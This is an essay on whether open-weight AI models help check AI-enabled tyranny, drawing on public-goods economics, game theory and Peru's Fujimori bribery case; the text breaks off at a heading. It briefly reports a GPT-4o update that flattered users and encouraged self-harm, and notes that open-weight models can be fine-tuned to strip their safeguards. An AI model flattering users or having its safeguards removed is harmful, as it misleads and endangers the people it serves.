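# Whether a single capable defender is enough to check AI-enabled tyranny

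## The argument that protection from tyranny takes many people

An AI model's weights are the numbers that its developer adjusts during training, and they hold what the model has learned. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights and, with enough computing power, run or modify the model without needing anything more from the developer. The weights of a closed model stay on the company's servers, and users send their requests to a service the company controls.

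Companies, researchers and officials disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of very capable models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and many other companies, argues for publishing them because open models spread capability widely, while reliance on a few closed ones creates "single points of failure". The signatories also concede that developers can't control weights once they release them.

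Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate that loss of control in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies. Users can also switch off the filters that come with an open model, or train it a little further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. People have already tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Yet Casper and colleagues attribute the main benefits of open weights, which are wider research and the decentralization of power, to the same lack of central control.

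The decentralization of power matters because of a second danger, AI-enabled tyranny, which is the use of AI by rulers, or by people seizing power, to surveil, silence or coerce a population without effective accountability. A government might have software read every private message, or match faces in a crowd against a register of citizens. It doesn't need open weights for this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names deep repression by authoritarian governments as part of a primary concern in the AI company's July 2026 statement on open-weight models. He adds that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

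### The argument

Many supporters of open release present it as a safeguard against concentrated power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by fast.ai, argues that whoever holds the full version of a powerful model has far more power than someone who can only use a restricted service. It contends that if AI becomes enormously powerful, this gap between a few holders and everyone else is unsustainable.

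One reply accepts that tyranny is a danger but denies that open weights do much about it. The version here is a reconstruction, since several writers hold parts of the argument but none of those named below states all of it.

1. One malicious holder of open weights can cause a disaster.
2. Resisting a tyrant takes many people acting together.
3. So the open release of a powerful model delivers its harms more surely than its protection.

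The first premise comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group, no mechanism reliably solves global problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered badly themselves. Devastation means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom focuses on two remedies, far stronger preventive policing and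 global governance, which for some inventions would mean real-time surveillance of the whole world. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but considers it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Only part of this supports premise 1 as it stands. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, "easy nukes", anyone can make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. One person with such a bomb can destroy a city, but civilization falls because hundreds of people would each do so. Another of Bostrom's scenarios fits better because premise 1 needs a technology with which one success is enough. In that scenario, a semi-skilled team of five works for a year on a biological agent, and a single release kills billions.

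Published AI models may come near that mark. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) record that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is weaker evidence than a test showing that the models do give such help. Users can remove such safeguards from models with open weights. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an online essay about open models, adds that people anywhere can download them anonymously, so no company can block a dangerous user the way Anthropic can block its own customers.

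The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), doubts that disaster would arrive all at once. The median incident on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks by non-state groups killed no one. Alexander reasons that AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that the first small attack would push governments into banning open models. Alexander also acknowledges that this reasoning could fail, because attempts are so rare and AI is improving so fast that nobody may try while an attack would still be small. Premise 1 therefore remains plausible for biology but is doubtful for ordinary hacking, where the damage builds up over many incidents and governments have time to react.

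The idea behind Premise 2 appears in older work unrelated to AI. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens, whose differences make it hard to solve without central direction. In a hypothetical example, a ruler confiscates the land of half the country and leaves the other half's land untouched. The injured half is too weak to resist alone, and the other half has little reason to take risks on its behalf. In Weingast's model, democracy is stable only when officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits, and an official who expects the country to stay divided has less reason to respect them.

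Resistance also has a free-rider problem. Everyone who suffers under a tyrant gains from the tyrant's fall, but only those who take part in an uprising risk prison or death for it. Each person therefore has a reason to leave resistance to others. Having a capable AI model on a laptop doesn't obviously change that incentive.

Even with both premises granted, the conclusion needs more. It compares how surely the two effects arrive and leaves out how large each one is. It also leaves out what happens if developers keep their weights to themselves. If Amodei is right that the worst model may be a secret one, a ban on open release would leave the tyrant's tool where it was and take a tool away from the tyrant's opponents. (Amodei does not ask for a ban, and says that Anthropic never has.)

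### Sum, minimum and maximum

The words "one" and "many" in the premises correspond to a distinction in economics. A public good is a benefit that a whole group shares, whoever paid for it. Economists had traditionally taken its level to be the simple total of what the members put in. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set two other rules beside that one. With x₁ to xₙ for the contributions of n people and X for the level of the good, the three are:

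- **Sum:** X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Neighbours pick up litter in a park, and every bag they fill makes the park cleaner. This is a summation good.
- **Minimum:** X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). Each housemate locks one outside door at night, and a single unlocked door lets the burglar in. This is a weakest-link good.
- **Maximum:** X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). A search party looks for a lost child, and whoever finds the child ends the search for everyone. This is a best-shot good.

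Premise 1 rests on the maximum rule, applied to harm, so the worst single act determines the damage, however well everyone else behaves. Safety from misuse is therefore a weakest-link good, only as great as the restraint of the least restrained person with a copy. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an online essay on artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), argues that the more holders such a system has, the more likely it is that one of them will be vicious enough to use it for extreme destruction.

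Premise 2 is closest to the sum rule, except that the total has to reach a threshold. Ten people in a square achieve nothing, but half a million may bring down a government. This makes protection from tyranny a threshold good, a benefit that appears only when at least k people contribute. If each of n people either acts or does not, Hirshleifer's minimum rule is the extreme case where everyone has to act (k = n), and his maximum rule is the one where any single person is enough (k = 1). Premise 2 is then the claim that k is large, and simple probability can be used to work out how fast the chance of success falls as k rises.

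The best-shot reply to the argument is that k may be 1, meaning one defender might be enough to check an abuse. A defender here is any person, group, region, company or state that tries to expose or stop the abuse. It could be a journalist with the right recording, a network of dissidents, a city that the opposition governs, or a rival state. A city or a network counts as one defender even though the people in it have a lot of coordinating to do.

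Bostrom's reasoning about motives lends the reply some support. Bostrom holds that for any action, however imprudent or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it, and infers that a few would destroy cities. By the same reasoning, a few would ruin themselves to expose a ruler. An open model could give such a person a tool that no company can withdraw, even if a ministry orders it to. If one defender is enough, the pessimist can no longer argue that protection takes more people than harm does. The outcome then depends on how many good and bad users there are and what stands in their way.

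Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall further short under the best-shot rule than under the ordinary sum, because anyone who could do the job can hope that somebody else will. The shortfall is smaller under the weakest-link rule, since anyone who contributes less lowers the level for everyone, including themselves. This offers little reassurance about misuse, where the trouble comes from people who do not want the good at all. Even if one defender would be enough, that doesn't ensure that anyone will take on the task. A defender also faces an opponent who can respond with arrests, censorship and counter-accusations.

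The dispute over the balance between attack and defence is easily confused with this one. The signatories of the Microsoft letter want those defending against hackers to have models comparable to the hackers' own. Amodei replies that a capable model might help someone weaponize a pandemic virus quickly, while defence against it would take years of work in the best case. This is a separate dispute because a country could be helpless against an engineered virus and still have a single newspaper capable of bringing down its president.

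Some people who favour central control themselves rely on a best-shot defender. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum essay, accepts something close to premise 1 and infers that a central authority must hold the dangerous technology first and keep it from everyone else. Its author thinks life under such an authority would "probably" be acceptable, because a few altruists among the powerful, with weapons of their own to deter the rest, would be enough to secure a good life for everybody. A commenter objects that many people also have an urge to dominate others, often stronger than their altruism. The commenter argues that ordinary people gained political weight when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and that they keep it only while they can threaten the powerful. This is an argument for spreading the means of violence, which goes well beyond exposing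 an abuse. Both sides make protection depend on who is able to act, but neither gives a case in which a lone defender succeeded or failed.

### Five steps from abuse to remedy

Whether one defender is enough also depends on what the defender has to do. Checking an abuse of power usually involves five steps:

1. **Detecting:** someone outside the ruler's circle, or disloyal to it, learns that the abuse is happening.
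2. **Proving:** someone gathers evidence that would convince people who do not already distrust the ruler.
3. **Publishing:** the evidence reaches the public, or people with the power to act, despite censorship.
4. **Coordinating a response:** enough people protest, strike, vote or refuse orders at the same time.
5. **Enforcing a remedy:** someone with the power to compel makes the abuse stop, and those responsible lose office or face a penalty.

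The number of people needed, k, depends on the step. For example, the police in a capital city might secretly run face recognition on film of a demonstration and send the names to employers, who dismiss the people on the list. One clerk who sees the list is enough to detect this. Proof may take a second person, perhaps a technician who can show that the file is genuine. An open-weight model running on the technician's own computer could sort thousands of records without sending any of them to an outside company. One newspaper can publish the evidence, if an independent one survives. Later steps take more people. A general strike needs many participants, and a judge's order to delete the list has force only if police officers carry it out. A model that reads records quickly does nothing to make them obey.

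When ending an abuse requires all five steps, the minimum rule governs the sequence even if the maximum rule governs most of the steps. If one person detects, proves and publishes the abuse but nobody can enforce the judge's order, the police still have their list. Weingast's coordination problem arises at the last two steps, where premise 2 is much more convincing than at the first three.

The steps also affect one another. Publication can reduce the number of people who must take a risk later. Once a recording has aired on television, everyone knows that everyone else has seen it, and officials who were loyal the day before may start to wonder who will be left to protect them.

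## How the odds change with the number of defenders needed

Suppose a security ministry secretly uses software to read private messages, and 1,000 people are each trying to get hold of proof. Some are journalists, some are engineers with access to a server, and nearly all of them will fail. Let N be the number of people trying and p the chance that any one of them succeeds. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so that one person's success or failure doesn't alter anyone else's chances. It is easiest to start with the chance that everybody fails. Each person fails with probability 1 − p, and independent probabilities multiply, so all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

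P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If N = 1,000 people each have an independent chance p = 0.001 of getting the proof, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 per cent.

Now suppose that one success isn't enough and the abuse comes to light only if at least k people succeed. The chance that exactly j of them do is C(N, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N−j), where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of N. Adding this up for every j from 0 to k − 1 gives the chance of falling short, and subtracting that total from 1 gives the chance of at least k successes. For the same 1,000 people the results are:

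| Successes required (k) | Chance of reaching k |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.4% |

This arithmetic is the basis for the claim that protection is less certain than harm. If harm takes one person and protection takes five, the same 1,000 people, with the same abilities, are over 170 times more likely to cause harm than to protect against it.

However, the fall is so steep because of the numbers chosen. A thousand people who each have a one in a thousand chance will produce one success on average, far fewer than five. With 5,400 people, the chance of at least five successes returns to about 63 per cent. A tool that made each of the original 1,000 people 5.4 times as likely to succeed would have the same effect. A large k is therefore no great obstacle as long as N × p is larger still.

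The first formula also applies to misuse, with N as the number of malicious users. If 100 malicious users each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 per cent. If a better model doubled everyone's chances, the risk of disaster would rise from 10 to 18 per cent, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 defenders succeeds would rise from 63 to 86 per cent. The defenders gain more percentage points, but the risk of disaster nearly doubles, and which matters more depends on how bad the disaster is.

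### When everyone fails at once

A government doesn't have to defeat 1,000 people one by one. It might cut off the internet, or order an AI company to close every account in the country. Let s be the chance of a shutdown that disables everybody together. Anyone can succeed only if the shutdown doesn't happen, so:

P(at least one) = (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

With a shutdown risk of s = 0.4, the 63 per cent falls to 38 per cent. With 10,000 defenders, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the result is about 60 per cent, the maximum for any number of defenders at that risk. Doubling the original 1,000 defenders to 2,000 gives 52 per cent, while keeping 1,000 and reducing the shutdown risk to 0.1 gives 57 per cent.

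Open weights have their clearest mathematical advantage here, because a company can cut off everyone who depends on its service at once, but it can't cut off people who have downloaded a model. A power cut or a wave of arrests would still stop them all. A smaller risk is that people who use the same model share its errors. For example, if it misreads documents in a local dialect, it misreads them for everyone who relies on it.

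### Why a capable person may stay silent

People who could expose an abuse choose whether to try, and their choice depends on what they expect others to do. The calculations so far leave this out by treating p as fixed.

If N clerks have all seen the same incriminating file, they may face a game that economists call the volunteer's dilemma. In this game, every clerk gains b if anyone publishes the file, and each clerk who publishes loses c, which is smaller than b. Each clerk would publish if the others were certain to stay silent, but would much rather somebody else did it.

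Suppose each clerk publishes with the same probability q. A clerk who publishes ends up with b − c for certain. A clerk who waits gets b unless the other N − 1 all wait too, which is worth b × [1 − (1 − q)^(N−1)] on average. At equilibrium these two amounts must be equal, since otherwise every clerk would switch to whichever was better. Setting them equal gives (1 − q)^(N−1) = c/b. The chance that all N clerks stay silent is (1 − q)^N, which works out as:

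P(nobody acts) = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If the loss from publishing is half the gain (c/b = 0.5), two clerks each publish half the time, and the file stays secret 25 per cent of the time. With ten clerks, each publishes only 7 per cent of the time, and the chance that the file stays secret rises to 46 per cent. As N grows, that chance approaches c/b, or 50 per cent. Adding potential defenders always improved the odds in the first formula, but here it worsens them because each person relies more on the others to publish.

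Reducing c, what a clerk loses by acting, helps a good deal. At c/b = 0.1, ten clerks all stay silent only 8 per cent of the time. An open AI model can save a clerk weeks of reading through files, but if most of c is the risk of prison, c/b barely changes. Once c exceeds b, nobody in the mathematical model acts. But the benefit b can include benefits to other people, so a clerk who cares a lot about strangers has a larger b than one who doesn't.

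The game also has equilibria in which one particular person always acts and the rest always wait. These are stable as long as everyone knows who is supposed to act. In many countries, a newspaper with an investigative desk fills this role, which avoids the dilemma, but the police will also know where to find it.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested the theory in laboratory groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Everyone received 1 if somebody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2. The benefit to each member was therefore 0.8, and c/b was 0.25. People volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer, which contradicts it.

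*Application*, an online textbook chapter that reanalyses the data, fits a model in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes pick the worse one. The table compares the model's fitted rates with the equilibrium above. The last two columns follow from the rates, assuming group members choose independently.

| Group size | Each volunteers, in theory | Each volunteers, fitted | Nobody volunteers, in theory | Nobody volunteers, fitted |
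|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

The errors move everyone's rate of volunteering towards 50 per cent. In a group of twelve, people therefore volunteer more often than the theory predicts, and when twelve people each volunteer a fifth of the time, at least one usually does. *Yes, I'll do it* (2019) describes an experiment in which people played only once, in groups of 3 to about 100. A higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups, and volunteering neither rose nor fell steadily as groups grew.

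These results offer mild encouragement that a lone defender will come forward, but the participants risked small sums of money. In the fitted model, errors become rarer as their consequences get worse, so it would predict far fewer people volunteering by mistake if the penalty were ten years in prison. Goeree and colleagues also found that some people volunteered much more often than others, and this finding may carry over better to high stakes. In a big enough population, a few people may be willing to act despite a penalty that would deter almost everyone else.

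### Who free-rides, and when

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) compared all three rules in the laboratory to test Hirshleifer's prediction that free riding is worst under the best-shot rule and mildest under the weakest-link rule. When subjects contributed in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory under each rule. When subjects chose at the same time, with sealed bids, they still made some progress towards the theoretical ideal.

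In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian explains why taking turns has this effect. Two people maintain a computer system, and one moves first. Under the best-shot rule, the first person can often do nothing, knowing that the second will then find it worthwhile to do the whole job. Under the weakest-link rule, the second person will at most match the first, so the first chooses the highest level of effort that both are willing to make.

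Free riding under the best-shot rule isn't bad in itself, since it would be wasteful for twenty people to risk prison when one publication is enough. But the person who acts may do too little, or may be the wrong person. In Varian's model, the whole effort falls on whoever has the highest ratio of benefit to cost, who need not be the person who could do it most easily. An exile who cares intensely about a surveillance programme might spend a year reconstructing it from outside, while a ministry technician who could copy the evidence in an afternoon does nothing.

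Varian also shows that when people's costs differ, a larger group is more reliable under the best-shot rule, because the outcome depends on the person with the lowest cost and a larger group is likely to include someone whose cost is lower still. Reliability falls as the group grows under the weakest-link rule, where the outcome depends on the person with the highest cost. The best-shot result partly answers the volunteer's dilemma, in which the clerks were more likely to stay silent as their number grew because they were all identical.

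### The side that must hold every front

Varian has a simple model of a struggle over one system, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. The attacker gives up altogether if protecting the system costs less, relative to what it is worth to the side protecting it, than attacking it costs relative to what it is worth to the attacker. Under this model, a ruler with a single file to keep secret and a great deal to lose could deter every attempt to get it.

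The ruler's position is worse when there are many files in many places. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) analyse a contest on several fronts in which the defender has to hold all of them and the attacker needs to win only one. When the contest is about secrecy, the tyrant is the defender and the people trying to expose the abuse are the attackers. The tyrant has to stop every clerk, editor and server from leaking. A ruler who bribes the press has the same problem, because one channel that refuses the money can break the story.

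The model makes these assumptions, which Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010), in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, set out in full:

- Both sides decide at the same time how much to spend on each of m fronts, and they lose what they spend whether they win or not.
- A side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total spending there. If the ruler spends three times as much as the opponent, the ruler wins that front 75 per cent of the time.
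- The result on one front doesn't affect the others.
- The ruler receives a prize worth R for holding every front, and the opponent receives one worth D for breaking through anywhere.
- Both sides want the highest average gain and have no particular dislike of risk.

As long as R is at least (m − 1) × D, the ruler spends R/D times as much as the opponent on each front. The ruler therefore holds any one front with probability R/(R + D), and all of them with probability [R/(R + D)]^m. If the secret is worth ten times as much to the ruler as exposure is to the opponent, the ruler keeps it 91 per cent of the time with one front, 68 per cent with four and 35 per cent with eleven.

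With more than eleven fronts, the ruler can expect to gain nothing from the contest, and the ruler's best strategy is to give up some of the time without spending anything. The ruler fights with probability R/((m − 1) × D) and, when fighting, holds every front with probability ((m − 1)/m)^m. With 21 fronts, the ruler fights half the time and keeps the secret 18 per cent of the time. With 101 fronts, the ruler keeps the secret 4 per cent of the time. Clark and Konrad find that the ruler's expected gain falls to zero with enough fronts even if each front is easier to hold than to attack.

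Kovenock and colleagues had 96 students at Purdue University play the game with four fronts. Defenders won 200 tokens for holding all four, and attackers won 40 tokens in one version and 80 in another for breaking through on any one. Attackers broke through 51 per cent of the time when the prize was 40 and 68 per cent when it was 80, compared with the model's predictions of 52 and 74 per cent. The students' tactics fitted the model less well. In equilibrium attackers spread their spending over all four fronts, but the students attacked just one almost 45 per cent of the time. In a variant where the bigger spender on a front always wins it, concentrating on one front is the right strategy, and attackers attacked at most one more than 80 per cent of the time.

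So a side that values its prize five times as much can lose half its contests just because it has to win everywhere. This is good formal support for the best-shot reply in the early steps, where someone detects, proves and publishes an abuse. But it depends on the fronts being separate. A national internet shutdown protects hundreds of fronts with one decision, which brings the ruler closer to having a single front to hold. The model also leaves out the risk that secret police retaliate against the winner afterwards.

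A bigger problem is that the ruler doesn't necessarily lose when the secret comes out. If stopping an abuse takes five steps, a ruler who fails to prevent publication can still bribe the judge or split the opposition. Because the ruler has to block only one step, the disadvantage that Clark and Konrad describe shifts from the ruler to the people resisting, who have to succeed at all five.

### Between one and many

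Real tasks often fall between Hirshleifer's rules. Varian's illustration is a walled city. Its safety may depend on the total work put into one wall, on the lowest point of the wall, or on the highest of several walls, and Varian adds that many systems mix these cases. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, study the mixtures with a single formula. With equal weights for all contributors, it is:

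X = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + x_N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ sets how much the largest contribution counts. At ρ = 1, the formula is the ordinary sum. As ρ rises, the result approaches the maximum, and as ρ falls far below zero, it approaches the minimum. If two people contribute 3 and 4, the result is 7 at ρ = 1, 5 at ρ = 2 and about 4.02 at ρ = 10.

Proving an abuse is often like the middle value. The best witness or the clearest recording supplies most of the proof, and a second source helps but doesn't double the strength of the case. Cornes and Hartley show that when ρ is above 1, there are typically several stable patterns of who contributes. When ρ is high enough, those patterns are the same as under the pure best-shot rule. So even when two people could usefully work on a task, it may still fall to one of them, or they may face the same confusion about whose turn it is.

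At the other extreme, where everyone has to take part, Cornes and Hartley find a range of stable outcomes. Each person is willing to match the others' effort up to some limit, so any shared level of effort from zero up to the least willing person's limit can sustain itself. Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the best of these outcomes, but Cornes and Hartley report that experiments have not supported this. For example, if a general strike works only when every rail depot joins, it is as stable for all the depots to wait for one another as for all of them to walk out.

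### A ruler who wrongs one group at a time

The best formal support for Premise 2 is Weingast's model of citizens policing their rulers, because the model doesn't rely on anyone being ignorant or afraid. In the earlier example of the confiscated land, with invented numbers, two groups each own property worth 10, and the ruler seizes 6 from group A. Resisting costs each group 1 and works only if both resist, in which case A gets its property back.

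If groups A and B both resist, each ends up with 9. But B has 10 if it doesn't join, whatever A does, so it stays at home. A can't win alone, and it would have 3 after a failed revolt but 4 if it submits, so it submits. The ruler keeps the property even though both groups know exactly what has happened and choose sensibly.

Everyone in this story already knew about the seizure, so neither a journalist who exposed it nor an open model that sorted through the land registry in an hour would change anything.

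The outcome can change if B worries about being next. Let r be the chance that the ruler turns on B after getting away with robbing A, and suppose that joint resistance now would prevent it. By resisting, B gives up 1 to avoid an expected loss of 6 × r, which is worthwhile if r is more than one in six. If B thinks the risk is one in ten, the expected loss is 0.6 and B does not resist. Suppose one defender then leaks the ministry's plan, which includes B's districts, and B's estimate rises to one in two. The expected loss is now 3, so the whole group has a self-interested reason to resist.

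This only works if each group expects the other to turn out, and the leak alone can't guarantee that. The groups also need to agree on which acts call for resistance. A written limit that everybody recognises, such as a fixed date for elections, can help because both groups can see when the ruler has broken it. If they disagree about whether A deserved to lose its land, even a full leak may leave them as divided as before.

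The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that no government in a historical sample had withstood a challenge by 3.5 per cent of its population at the movement's peak, which in a country of ten million would be 350,000 people. *The '3.5% rule'* (Robson, 2019) popularised the finding, claiming that movements of that size had never failed. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), Chenoweth describes the figure as a tendency rather than a law. Bahrain's movement of 2011–2014 appears to have failed with more than 6 per cent taking part, while most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 per cent. Organisation and momentum probably matter about as much as size. The figure suggests that the response step usually takes a crowd, but it does not fix k for any particular country.

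### Multiplying the steps

The five steps from abuse to remedy can now go into one calculation. For simplicity, treat detecting, proving and publishing as a single stage, exposure, and treat coordination and enforcement as another. An abuse ends only if both succeed, so:

P(remedy) = P(exposure) × P(enforcement once exposed)

If exposure succeeds 95 per cent of the time and enforcement 10 per cent, the chance of a remedy is 9.5 per cent. Perfect exposure would raise that chance to only 10 per cent, while raising enforcement to 20 per cent would double it to 19 per cent. A tool that helps only with exposure would therefore add very little in a country where newspapers already report abuses freely but the courts don't act on them.

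The same tool matters far more where exposure is rare. If only 10 per cent of abuses come to light, raising that to 50 per cent multiplies the chance of a remedy by five, whatever the odds of enforcement. Even then, the chance of a remedy may be small. The 1,000 people facing a possible shutdown had a 38 per cent chance of exposing the ministry's software. If enforcement succeeds one time in ten, their chance of stopping it was 3.8 per cent. Ten times as many people would raise that to 6 per cent, while doubling the odds of enforcement would raise it to 7.6 per cent.

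The 10 per cent is an illustration, and nobody has measured the true figure for AI surveillance. The nearest statistics concern the survival of whole democracies. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) cites work by the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, on 96 episodes between 1900 and 2019 in which a democracy began to decay. Nearly 70 per cent ended in complete authoritarian rule. Other studies found that most countries whose democracies broke down, especially in the last 30 years, eventually reversed course, though this may come too late for people the police have already arrested.

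Misuse also takes several steps. A person who wants to release a dangerous virus has to obtain a design, make the virus and spread it, and the probabilities of completing each step multiply, as they do for defenders. Saying that harm takes one person and protection takes many can therefore exaggerate the difference, because it leaves out the steps needed to cause harm. However, a small team can attempt all of its steps in private, while enforcing a court order requires the cooperation of police officers who may be loyal to the ruler.

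The chances of exposure and enforcement aren't fully independent, since a televised recording can weaken officials' loyalty. Suppose a dry report about a database leaves the chance of enforcement at 10 per cent, while a video of the president ordering the arrests raises it to 30. If the chance of exposure is 95 per cent, the video increases the chance of a remedy from 9.5 to 28.5 per cent.

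## One independent television channel: Peru in 2000

On 14 September 2000 Canal N, a small Peruvian cable channel, broadcast a video of the country's intelligence chief paying a congressman to change sides. Two days later President Alberto Fujimori promised new elections in which he would not run, and he was out of office before the end of November. AI played no part, but the case comes close to the best-shot ideal, in which one outlet that a ruler has failed to buy exposes him and he falls. It is also unusually well documented, because the intelligence chief asked the people he bribed for receipts.

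### The price of silence

Fujimori was a political novice when he won the presidency in 1990, and he relied heavily on Vladimiro Montesinos, a former army officer who ran the National Intelligence Service, or SIN. In 1992 Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution. Elections returned in 1995, but by 1998 Montesinos's main aim was to secure Fujimori a third term, which the constitution appeared to forbid. To get it, he bribed judges, politicians and broadcasters. He had many of them sign contracts, and he filmed them taking the cash. The tapes protected Montesinos because anyone who turned on him would be incriminated too.

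McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records to work out what each kind of recipient cost.

| Recipients | Typical monthly bribe | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000 for all judges |
| Television channels | $500,000 (Channel 2), $1.5 million (Channel 4) | over $3 million |

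The judges' total is partly a guess because the records for many of them are missing, but the gap is still very wide. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, cost five times as much as all the opposition politicians combined. In return for payment, Channel 2 agreed to clear its headlines with Montesinos every day and to interview no candidate without his written approval, under a contract that ran until election day, 9 April 2000.

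McMillan and Zoido infer from the size of the bribes that television was the check on power that Montesinos most needed to disable. A simpler explanation is that channel owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars wouldn't have tempted them. But the channels were heavily in debt, which should have made them cheaper to bribe. McMillan and Zoido put more weight on bargaining power. Fujimori's party held 51 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos could choose among 69 opposition members, and if one asked too much he could try another. He bribed twelve to change parties and five to stay in theirs as informers. On the Supreme Court, he needed only three of the five judges.

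Montesinos needed every television channel that had a large audience, so each owner could hold out for more money. *Camera Has Turned on Peru's TV Stations*, a newspaper article about the tapes, describes one negotiation. Ernesto Schutz, the owner of Channel 5, asked for at least $12 million. Montesinos offered $9 million, and Schutz told him it wasn't enough.

Canal N was the one channel that stayed independent. The publisher of *El Comercio*, an old and financially sound Lima newspaper, launched it in July 1999 as a subscription channel. Most Peruvians couldn't afford the fee, and its audience was only in the tens of thousands. McMillan and Zoido suggest that Montesinos may never have bought it because the owners valued their reputation too highly to sell, or because he thought the channel was too small to matter. On one of his tapes, he dismissed *El Comercio* for printing only 80,000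 copies and said he was worried about Channel 4, which reached two million people.

### Why each extra outlet raises the bill

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) gives the clearest formal argument that one defender can be enough. In its model, n news outlets all hold the same proof before an election that the ruler is corrupt. If even one outlet publishes it, every voter learns the truth and the ruler loses office, which he values at r. The story brings in a total of a in sales and advertising, split equally among the outlets that run it. The ruler can pay outlets to stay silent, but passing money to them is awkward and risky, so he has to spend τ for every 1 that an outlet receives.

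The cost of silencing them all follows in a few steps:

1. The ruler gains nothing by silencing only some of the outlets, since one report is enough to remove him. He therefore buys all of them or none.
2. An outlet that receives an offer can work out that the ruler is paying all the others too.
3. If it refuses, it will be the only one with the story and will earn the whole of a, rather than a share of a/n.
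4. It therefore won't accept less than a, which costs the ruler τ × a.
5. The same is true of every outlet, so the total bill is n × τ × a.
6. The ruler pays if the bill is no more than r, which means that he can silence at most r/(τ × a) outlets.

Suppose the story is worth $1 million to an outlet that has it alone, the ruler must spend $2 to get $1 to an outlet, and staying in office is worth $10 million to him. Each outlet then costs him $2 million, and he can afford five. If there are six, bribing them all would cost $12 million, so he pays nobody and all six publish. If each outlet had settled for its share of the lost revenue, the total would have been $2 million however many there were. The total grows with the number of outlets only because any one of them could publish the story alone. The ruler is in much the same position as the side that must hold every front in Clark and Konrad's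 contest, except that he pays the other side not to fight.

Besley and Prat offer some rough evidence from 88 countries. Where the state owned a large share of the newspaper market, the head of government had been in office for an average of 12.4 years, against 5.2 years elsewhere. Where a few newspapers dominated the market, the averages were 10.8 and 5.3 years. Besley and Prat warn against inferring causation from these figures, and a long-serving ruler has had more time to acquire newspapers.

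In the basic model, no outlet defends the public alone, which complicates the best-shot reply. Either every outlet takes the money or every outlet publishes, and the possibility of a lone defector only sets the price the ruler must pay. Besley and Prat also study a version in which outlets choose how much to spend on investigation, so only the best-equipped newsrooms find a well-hidden story. In the example above, where every outlet has a price, the ruler buys all three outlets if three find the story. He falls only if at least six find it, so one successful investigator is not enough.

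If one outlet will not sell at any price, no budget is large enough to buy them all. Canal N seems to have been such an outlet, but it doesn't fit the model's assumption that a single report informs every voter. Montesinos also behaved in a way the model rules out, paying the other channels more than $3 million a month while leaving Canal N free. That makes sense only if he believed that Canal N's viewers couldn't hurt him, and for more than a year they didn't. He once boasted that a press conference by the opposition candidate Alberto Andrade "never existed" because no television channel had shown it, but Canal N had.

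### How the tape got out

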